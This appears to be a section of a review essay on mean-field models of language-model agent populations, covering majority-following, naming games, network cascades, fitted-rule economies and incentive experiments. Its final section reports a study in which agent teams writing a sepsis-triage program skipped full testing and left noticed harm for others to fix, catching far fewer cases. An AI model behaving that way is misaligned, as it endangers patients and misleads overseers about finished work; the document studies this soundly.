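In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) measured β again for six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities at every group size, and β for DeepSeek stayed near 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β fell with N, and Itkin puts their critical sizes at roughly 900, 1,600 and 1,600. These numbers are not comparable with those in the table, because Itkin's criterion is β = 1, where the majority itself disappears.

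DeepSeek's critical size depends on the criterion. At β = 1.9, the continuum equation gives a 97% majority at any group size, so Itkin assigns no critical size, whereas the unanimity criterion would give e^(3.8), or about 45 agents. That figure is also doubtful, because Itkin reports that agents always followed a strong majority of m = 0.5, while the tanh rule with β = 1.9 gives a probability of only 87%. A single β may not describe both the response near an even split, which determines whether a majority forms, and the response near m = 1, which determines whether that majority becomes unanimous.

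Itkin attributes the decline in β to difficulty reading long lists. When he added the exact tally of opinions to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling. But when he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse as the lists grew. De Marzo and colleagues had similarly found only a mild decline when they gave GPT-4o nearly balanced lists of letters. It named the more frequent letter 83% of the time with 51 letters and 76% with 501. GPT-4o can apparently identify the majority in a long list when asked for it, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion to support.

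β does not always decline as groups grow. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 pairs of mostly political opinions. Models can prefer one opinion in a pair, so the fitted rule includes a bias h, which acts like the outside push in the majority-following example. In the three models they checked at group sizes from 20 to 500, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while h tended to shrink. A network study, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), also found strong majority-following in ChatGPT 5.6-sol.

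De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also tested the mean-field equation, which predicts that the largest bias a majority can withstand rises from 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3. For each of 20 opinion pairs per model, they ran ten simulations that started with a majority opposed to the bias (|m| = 0.9). The predicted boundary separated the pairs for which the majority persisted from those for which it collapsed. This is good evidence for the equation, because β and h describe individual responses, while the simulations show group behaviour. More than 60% of Gemma 3 27B's pairs fell in the bistable region, compared with about 30% of GPT-5 mini's.

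The equation was less useful for starting points near the border between two outcomes. For one pair of opinions on gender, groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always ended on one side, and groups that started at m = −0.8 nearly always ended on the other. From m = −0.4, some runs ended on each side, but a deterministic equation gives only one outcome for each starting point.

All five wordings of the prompt produced tanh curves, but β and h varied enough between wordings to move some pairs across the boundary. A measured response function therefore describes a model combined with a particular prompt.

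### The naming game

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to say the same word, without seeing the rest of the population. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran such games with language models in 2025. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) recounts that populations of 24 agents reliably settled on a shared name. The winning name varied between runs, but some names won more often than others. Critics suggested that the models might be reproducing material from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) restates that the populations favoured some names even when individual agents had no initial preference.

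Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used two words at a time and turned the game into a continuum model. Both players gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, including its partners' words, and the prompt does not mention a wider population. An agent's memory can be in any of 1,365 states. If xₖ is the share of agents in state k, then

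dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing a partner in state j. The first term removes agents from state k when they play, and the sum adds those who arrive there. The product xᵢxⱼ treats the two partners as independent, as Boltzmann did for colliding molecules. Memory causes no difficulty because it is part of the agent's state.

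### Biases that appear only in groups

Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 24 agents for each of eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. They compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the group settled on.

Some groups amplified their agents' initial preference. Others favoured one word even though their agents had no initial preference. Groups could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The favoured word also varied by model. For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical initial preferences, yet Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

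This can happen because an empty memory is only one of the 1,365 states. Suppose agents first choose A or B with equal probability, but choose B 60% of the time after a failed round. Half of the first rounds fail, so B becomes more common from the second round, although no agent preferred it at the start. Testing a single agent before it has played would not reveal this bias.

### When the outcome becomes certain

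As the population grew, one word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. For GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from 2 agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White").

This is because every population starts with empty memories, and from there the rate equation has a single path, which leads to one word. A finite population deviates from that path by about 1/√N. In a small group, this can be enough to reach states from which the other word wins. With 10,000 agents, the deviations are around 1%, so the favoured word still wins even if the path passes within a few per cent of such states.

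The outcome is certain only from this starting point. For GPT-4o, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven word pairs, so a large population that already agreed on the losing word would keep it. The equation also accounts for some failures to agree. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large simulated populations kept using both words.

In the large simulations, agents drew words from stored probabilities instead of querying the models live. Flint and colleagues had extracted the probability of each word for every memory state. They checked this method with Phi-4 and a memory of three rounds, querying the model 1,000 times in each of 64 states. The responses differed significantly from the stored probabilities in four states at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Smaller populations with live queries also gave similar results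 in three cases. But the stored probabilities also determine Pₖ(i, j), so agreement between the large runs and the rate equation tests the averaging, not the behaviour of 10,000 live models.

Later studies have the same constraint. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the stored probabilities because querying the models live would cost too much. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention approaches its mean-field value as simulated populations grow from 100 to 10,000.

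### Chance against a weak bias

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, estimates the size at which a bias outweighs chance. In his model a speaker draws a word from its own probabilities, and the listener shifts its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. If speakers have a small constant bias h towards one of two words, that word wins with a probability of about

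1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α))

With α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, the favoured word wins 60% of the time among 8 agents and 99% of the time among 100. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but the same word won consistently with 800.

Without a bias, chance alone brings a finite group to agreement, much as copying aligns small groups of fish. Tanaka predicts that the number of interactions needed to reach agreement grows as N², and experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 found growth close to this.

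De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, queried three small open models live, in groups of 50 to 150. A listener accepts a proposed word with probability π if it already knows the word and φ if it does not. After accepting, both agents forget all their other words. For two words, let u be the share of agents who know only the first minus the share who know only the second, and let z be the share who know both. The mean-field equations give

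du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1) u

so a majority grows only if 3π − 2φ > 1. For the model Phi-3 at the most random output setting, π was about 0.3 and φ was close to zero, which puts it just below the threshold. The groups agreed anyway. They may have been small enough to agree by chance, or the equation may have failed because it treats π and φ as constant when both changed during the runs. Much larger groups could distinguish the two explanations.

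Phi-3 groups were slowest at the least random setting, even though π was about 0.75, well above the threshold. Their agents accumulated more than 30 words each, which an equation for two words leaves out.

### Rules that change with group size

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that large groups fail to agree, while Flint and colleagues found that large groups agree on a predictable word. These results are compatible because the prompt depends on group size only in the first study. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, the prompt contains at most five past rounds, whether the population has 24 members or 10,000. The response function therefore stays the same as agents are added, as the mean-field limit requires, and a larger population only reduces the effect of chance. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's majority experiment, the prompt lists N − 1 opinions, so adding agents changes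 the prompt, and in the older models this lowered β.

The usual limit assumes that the rule does not change with N. If it does change, the equation can still be accurate at each size if β is measured at that size. If β were 1.5 in a group of 50 and 0.8 in a group of 500, the equation would correctly predict a 93% majority in the first and an even split in the second. Using the value from 50 agents for 500 would give the wrong answer, and adding more agents would not correct it. The same problem arose with the fish, whose fitted rate of copying also varied with group size.

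The two studies also differ in how long agreement can last. In most of the naming games, an agent with only one word in memory repeats it with near certainty, so agreement persists. Under the tanh rule, every agent always has some chance of dissenting, so unanimity gets harder as N grows, even if β is constant. With β fixed at 1.7, about 43 of a thousand agents would dissent.

Giving agents a tally instead of a list could keep the rule the same at every group size. But GPT-4o followed even narrow majorities when given a tally, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did without one. In all three cases the response jumps at m = 0, so the continuum equation would fail for a group that starts evenly split, as it does for majority-followers with a very large β. It should work well for a group that starts with a clear majority.

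### Identical copies and mixed groups

Identical copies make the mathematics easier, but they also share their biases. If each of 1,000 copies independently gives the wrong answer 55% of the time, the majority is wrong 99.9% of the time. Interaction can strengthen the bias. With β = 0.8 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured opinion 54% of the time, but the population settles with 67% holding it. This bias is the same in every run, unlike common noise, so a researcher can measure it in one agent and include it in the equation.

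Even when agents' errors are independent, they can cause a mean-field error that doesn't shrink as agents are added, if the agents' response is nonlinear. Itkin fitted a model to DeepSeek's decisions in a simulated economy and gave each agent its own distorted reading of a shared figure. The mean-field error shrank as 1/√N for spending, where the response was nearly linear, but stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents for the decision to work. It persisted because the average response to many distorted figures differs from the response to the true figure. An equation that used the average response would avoid this error.

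Combining different models may not cancel their biases. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that the biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated across topics, most strongly when both models came from the same family. But each population in their study, and in that of Flint and colleagues, contained copies of a single model, so neither study tested a mixture.

A continuum model of a mixture needs a separate average for each type of agent. Suppose half the agents have β = 3 and the other half choose at random (β = 0). The overall average then satisfies m = ½ tanh(3m), which gives a majority of 71%. A model that gave every agent the average β of 1.5 would predict 93%.

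In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed language-model agents with people. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. The table gives the average similarity of the final descriptions, and higher values mean closer agreement.

| Share of AI agents | Similarity | Change from the all-human group |
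|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 0.725 | +4% |

The agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's before the game, and they changed less during it. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, they tended to move towards the people's descriptions, although with only three agents this difference was not statistically significant. At 33.3% and above, the people moved more towards the agents. Groups with intermediate shares of agents agreed least because neither side fully adopted the other's descriptions. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model at 33.3%, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.725, so the dip in agreement depends on the model as well as on the share of agents. They varied the composition of the groups but did not test the effect of group size.

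## Language-model agents on networks and under incentives

Agents on a social network, unlike those in a fully mixed group, see only what their own contacts do, and one agent may follow three accounts while another follows 150. A response function estimated from one large group therefore predicts the outcome on a network only if agents respond the same way regardless of how many contacts they have.

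### How agents decide to share a post

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that all ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing a political post. Each time more of an agent's contacts share it, the language model receives the post, the current number of contacts who have shared it, and an instruction to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement. It answers yes or no to sharing the post, with no memory of earlier answers. Sharing is permanent, and the cascade ends after a round with no new sharers.

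Two of the three networks link agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent links to three existing ones and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. This produces hubs with up to 155 contacts, although 71% of the agents have three to five.

Baumann and Starnini also measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when m of those contacts have shared it. They sent the prompt from the simulation 200 times for each combination of m and k, which took about two million queries per post.

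Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. Agents shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, although the fraction was the same. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share when about 30% of their contacts (roughly 6) had done so, and agents with 152 contacts when about 10% (roughly 15) had.

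The post matters most to agents with few contacts.

| Post | f(1, 2) | f(1, 3) | Fraction of 20 contacts that makes sharing more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 29% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | 34% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 32% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 28% |

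### From single decisions to a cascade

An agent gets another chance to share each time one more contact does. If it ends with m sharing contacts, it has answered at counts 1, 2, and so on up to m, unless it shared earlier. Without memory its answers are independent, so the probability that it declined every time is the product of the separate probabilities of declining. The probability that it has shared is therefore

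F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

With f = 0.2 at each of three counts, F is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. If several contacts share in the same round, the simulation still queries the agent at each count in turn, so the order in which contacts share does not affect the final result.

The remaining unknown is how many contacts share. Baumann and Starnini use an equation that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a random link shares, ρ₀ the fraction of agents who share at the start, pₖ the fraction with k contacts, and z the average number of contacts. A random link leads to an agent with k contacts with probability kpₖ/z, because such an agent sits at the end of k links. Then

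q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ (kpₖ/z) A(k, q)

where A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of the agent's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. The contact at the far end of the link does not count, because the agent has to share before it can influence that contact. The equation treats the other contacts as independent, which is reasonable if the network has few short loops. Once q is known, the same kind of average over all k contacts gives the final size of the cascade.

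Suppose, for example, that everyone has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. The equation becomes

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)(3q² − 2q³)

The cascade grows from the first sharers, so it stops at the smallest solution. If 10% of agents share at the start, that solution is q = 1/6, and 22% of the population ends up sharing. If more than 1/9 (11.1%) share at the start, the only solution is q = 1 and everyone ends up sharing.

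The equation predicted the live cascades well. On the denser random network, the starting fraction needed to reach half the agents ranged across the four posts from 5.9% to 20.6% in live runs and from 5.8% to 21.1% in the equation. On the network with hubs, it ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% in live runs and from 4.4% to 13.3% in the equation. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near the tipping points to the finite number of agents.

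Part of this agreement follows from the design. A live agent's decision depends only on the post, m and k, so a random draw from f should be statistically identical to a query. The comparison therefore tests the measurement of f and the cascade equation, and gives little evidence about agents that see more than a count. Still, the post about the police spread slightly earlier in live runs than f predicts. Baumann and Starnini do not explain why, but sampling errors in f, of up to 3.5 percentage points for each case, may contribute.

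### What an average over contacts gets wrong

To test whether the number of contacts matters for the prediction, Baumann and Starnini replaced f with its average over all values of k in the network, as a function of the fraction m/k. On the network with hubs, the predicted final share was then wrong by 0.17 to 0.38, averaged over starting fractions from 0.5% to 30%. The averaged response predicted a large cascade starting from at most 1% of agents.

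The average fails there because it gives every number of contacts, k, the same weight. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but carry 94% of the weight in the average, and a smaller fraction of them share. Weighting each k by the number of agents who have it cuts the mean error over all posts and networks from 0.14 to 0.09, and weighting by links cuts it to 0.08. But both weightings make the prediction worse in three of the twelve cases.

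For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, averaging causes the opposite error. Most agents there have very few contacts, so a small cascade can grow only if one sharing contact is often enough to make an agent share. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared, the true probability that the agent shares is 0.82, but the average gives 0.45. In the live runs, this post jumped to about 73% of agents from a starting fraction of about 1.6%. The averaged response did not reproduce the jump and underestimated the final share by up to 50 percentage points.

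A response measured in a single large group does no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts. When they applied it to the fraction of contacts sharing the post, the post spread widely in every network from the smallest starting fraction, but it hardly spread at all when they used the number of sharing contacts instead.

The error from averaging disappears if all agents have the same number of contacts, or degree. On networks where agents had seven contacts on average, the error grew from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30 as Baumann and Starnini made the degrees more unequal. No correction based on the network alone would work, because the ratio of the error to the strength of the degree dependence differed by a factor of about two between posts on the same network.

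These results come from one small language model, one prompt and four posts. The agents have no memory and almost no persona, and the networks are artificial, with few triangles. The number of cases needed to measure f grows with the square of the largest k, so a modeller would have to interpolate for networks with large hubs. Baumann and Starnini leave open whether responses are regular enough for that.

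### Repeated contact with the same neighbours

Knowing each agent's number of contacts may still not be enough to predict the outcome. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* simulates naming games on networks of up to 100,000 agents, using stored responses from four language models. When the choice was between "she" and "he" and the responses came from GPT-4o, "she" won every run in large fully mixed populations. On a random network where every agent had four contacts, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

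By elimination, the reversal arises because agents keep meeting the same few partners, whose memories become correlated with their own. Chance in a finite population cannot explain it, since it grows with N, and neither can differences in degree, since all agents have the same degree and their memories do not record it. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement. More often, sparse networks only slowed agreement, by up to a factor of twelve.

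The same study measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established word on a network with hubs. The median number needed was 3% of the population if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. An equation that uses only the overall share of committed agents would give the same result for all three placements.

### Pooling answers over a network

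Agents on a network may also have different information. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) studies agents that each hold some documents and exchange answers to a common question. Its equation has a separate distribution of answers for each in-degree, the number of agents that an agent listens to.

In a version where answers are only true or false, let θ be the probability that a random link carries a true answer. An agent with in-degree l switches from false to true at an average rate A_l(θ), and back at a rate B_l(θ). In the long run, it gives the true answer a fraction A_l/(A_l + B_l) of the time. Averaging this fraction over all agents, weighted by how many others listen to each one, gives a new value Φ(θ), and the population is in a steady state when θ = Φ(θ). Jain and colleagues prove that there is only one steady state if agents respond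 weakly enough to each other compared with how readily they change their answers on their own.

They tested the full equation on 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents. After they fitted it to the first 150 interactions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.93 with the observed share of true answers, depending on how they estimated the switching probabilities. The relative entropy is more informative, because two curves that rise and level off can correlate strongly even at different heights. It was about 0.04, which by Pinsker's inequality allows errors of up to 14 percentage points.

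In separate experiments with 100 Llama 3.1 agents, more agents ended with the true answer when those with the most listeners held the correct documents. For facts that had changed since the model's training, accuracy fell as the group grew from 10 to 500. But the network changed too, because a group of 10 cannot contain an agent with 50 listeners, so these runs do not isolate the effect of group size.

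Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, prove a mean-field limit for a simpler version with true, false and "don't know" answers. The limit has a single equilibrium, which the population approaches from any starting state, if each possible change of answer has a probability of at least ε and the probabilities change slowly enough with the state of the population. The second condition is strict. With ε = 0.05, moving a tenth of the population from false to true must change an agent's probability of any answer by less than 1.5 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that conform strongly, and so could support several stable outcomes. It assumes that agents follow the fitted probabilities, so its relevance to live language models depends on how well those probabilities describe them.

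### Replacing agents with fitted rules

Measured responses can replace live queries altogether, as they did in the large naming games. Itkin did this for EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are language-model agents that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. He replaced the households with a twelve-parameter rule fitted to a few thousand of DeepSeek's decisions. Collecting 6,000 decisions cost $0.67.

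The original economy had a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation. With 100 fitted households, Itkin obtained −0.73 or −0.66 when DeepSeek had reasoned before answering and −0.43 or +0.04 when it had not, depending on the wording of the prompt. A fitted rule therefore describes how one model behaves with a particular prompt and reasoning setting. Itkin also found that the economy's other published pattern, a strong link between unemployment and output, appears even if households decide at random, because the simulation calculates output from the number of people working. Reproducing that link is therefore not evidence that the rule is right.

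The earlier example of work and spending came from the same fitted rule. Its accuracy in a large population depends on which information the agents share. If they all receive the same inflation figure, the average response is the response to that figure, even if the response is nonlinear. The remaining error comes only from independent noise and falls as 1/√N.

The error that persisted in the work decision, where each agent misread the figure in its own way, is called Jensen bias. Suppose an agent works with probability 0.95 when it reads the figure correctly, 0.99 when it reads it too high and 0.87 when it reads it too low. If half the agents read it too high and half too low, the average probability is 0.93. The equation predicts 0.95, and this error of 0.02 does not shrink as the number of agents grows.

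Let b be this bias and s the standard deviation of the individual responses. The random error s/√N is larger than b in small populations and smaller in large ones. The two are equal at

N* = s²/b²

In the example, s is 0.06 and N* is 9, so adding agents beyond about nine barely improves the prediction. For small misreadings, b is about half the curvature of the response times the variance of the misreadings.

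Itkin's formula gives N* ≈ 29 for DeepSeek's decision to work, which is strongly curved, and about 25,000 for spending, which is almost linear. These figures are rough, since the simulated errors for work level off at N ≈ 140.

In a third arrangement, everyone in a community shares the same misreading. The error then stays constant as the communities grow and falls only as more communities are added, just as shared noise limits averaging in any large population. Itkin repeated the tests with rules fitted to 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. The predictions for common and community signals held in 12 of the 13 sets, but the size of the Jensen bias varied widely between models.

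These tests again check only the averaging, because the populations consisted of fitted rules. Itkin worked alone and wrote down his predictions in advance, but he added them to the public record together with the results, so readers cannot confirm from it which came first. He also explained the bias in the work decision only after two of his predictions for it had failed. The formula for the bias is elementary mathematics and holds regardless of that record, though the values of N* depend on his fits.

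### Incentives that work in steps

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents choose among 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15. An agent at position k receives g(12 − |k − 12|), which rises from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents at position 0 also receive a bonus γ, which represents control by an overseer, and all agents receive a further reward for matching their neighbours' positions. They know the payoffs and see where their neighbours are.

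Qian tested a law that predicts the population's average distance from position 0:

distance ∝ Vg/γ

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Under this law, doubling the bonus would halve the distance if V stayed the same. The law assumes that random variation keeps the agents spread out, and Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value for an even spread. In all 72 runs V was lower, with a maximum of 4.85 and a median of zero.

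The table gives the average distance from position 0 over eight runs.

| Bonus γ | Peak pay 12g = 3 | Peak pay 12g = 8.4 | Peak pay 12g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the bonus exceeded the peak pay, every agent chose position 0. When it was lower, the agents usually gathered near position 12. For intermediate bonuses, the outcome could depend on chance. With γ = 6 and a peak pay of 8.4, seven runs ended between positions 10 and 15, and one near 0.

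Under Qian's own rules, the test was inconclusive because the population never met the law's assumptions. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller language model also failed to test the law, one because the response was too weak to measure and the other because the agents ignored the payoffs. Qian concludes that smooth mean-field models do not describe any population tested so far.

That conclusion holds for a law in which a slightly larger bonus always produces a slightly smaller distance, but mean-field equations need not behave this way. The payoffs alone already produce a step, because an agent that maximises its own payoff and ignores its neighbours would choose position 0 when γ exceeds 12g and position 12 otherwise. When the two payoffs are close, the reward for staying with neighbours can hold a group at either position. An equation with two stable fixed points behaves the same way.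 The majority-followers at β = 1.5 also mostly agree, and they switch sides only if a push exceeds a threshold.

One could test such an equation by measuring how a single agent's choice depends on its neighbours' positions and using that relationship to predict the runs. Qian has published every model response, which might be enough for a first attempt.

Qian also tested changes of 0.5 in the payoff parameters. Starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, raising γ had no visible effect, while lowering g moved all eight populations to position 0. The comparison is uneven, because the first change raises the bonus by 8% and the second cuts the peak pay by 71%. Still, the results illustrate that a change in incentives may have no visible effect until it crosses a threshold.

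In another part of the study, agents bet against each other on a hidden fact. Three agents had sensors with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%, and after 40 rounds the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. Even two agents with identical information finished with clearly unequal wealth in two of the four valid runs, because they bet everything and a single wrong bet could ruin one of them. An average weighted by wealth would then depend on one or two agents, even though the agents started as equals.

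Like Itkin, Qian worked alone. The criteria for success were public before the runs began, which makes the negative result more credible. But the main experiment used one language model and only 20 agents, and Qian lists tests on other companies' models as future work.

### Teams with a safety lead

Agents can also differ because someone gives them different jobs. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that on 12 tasks, teams of agents achieved business goals better than a single agent but were less aligned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by comparing single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders.

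In one task, the agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program must catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. Programs written by teams caught a smaller share of cases than those written by single agents, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

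Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed harm they more often left it for others to fix. This behavior, too, changes with group size. If a single agent runs the full test 90% of the time, a team of nine independent agents would have the same chance of at least one running it if each did so only 23% of the time. So if a team tests less often than a single agent, its members must be testing far less often than they would alone.

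The team did better when the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. The effect was uneven on two of the models. When the manager also wrote a safety specification, the gain rose to 32 points, and this was the most reliable change.

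Controlling for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the safety lead's estimated effect by 76%, which supports the explanation. However, another language model labelled these behaviours, and its input included how each run had ended. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. All the models came from one company.

Srinivasan and colleagues also gave every coder the same instruction, to take responsibility for the safety of the whole program, but this did not reliably close the gap. A continuum model of the team would need a separate variable for the safety lead, as for any other agent with a large influence. Averaging over the other coders would also achieve little, because there are only seven and each works on a different part of the program.
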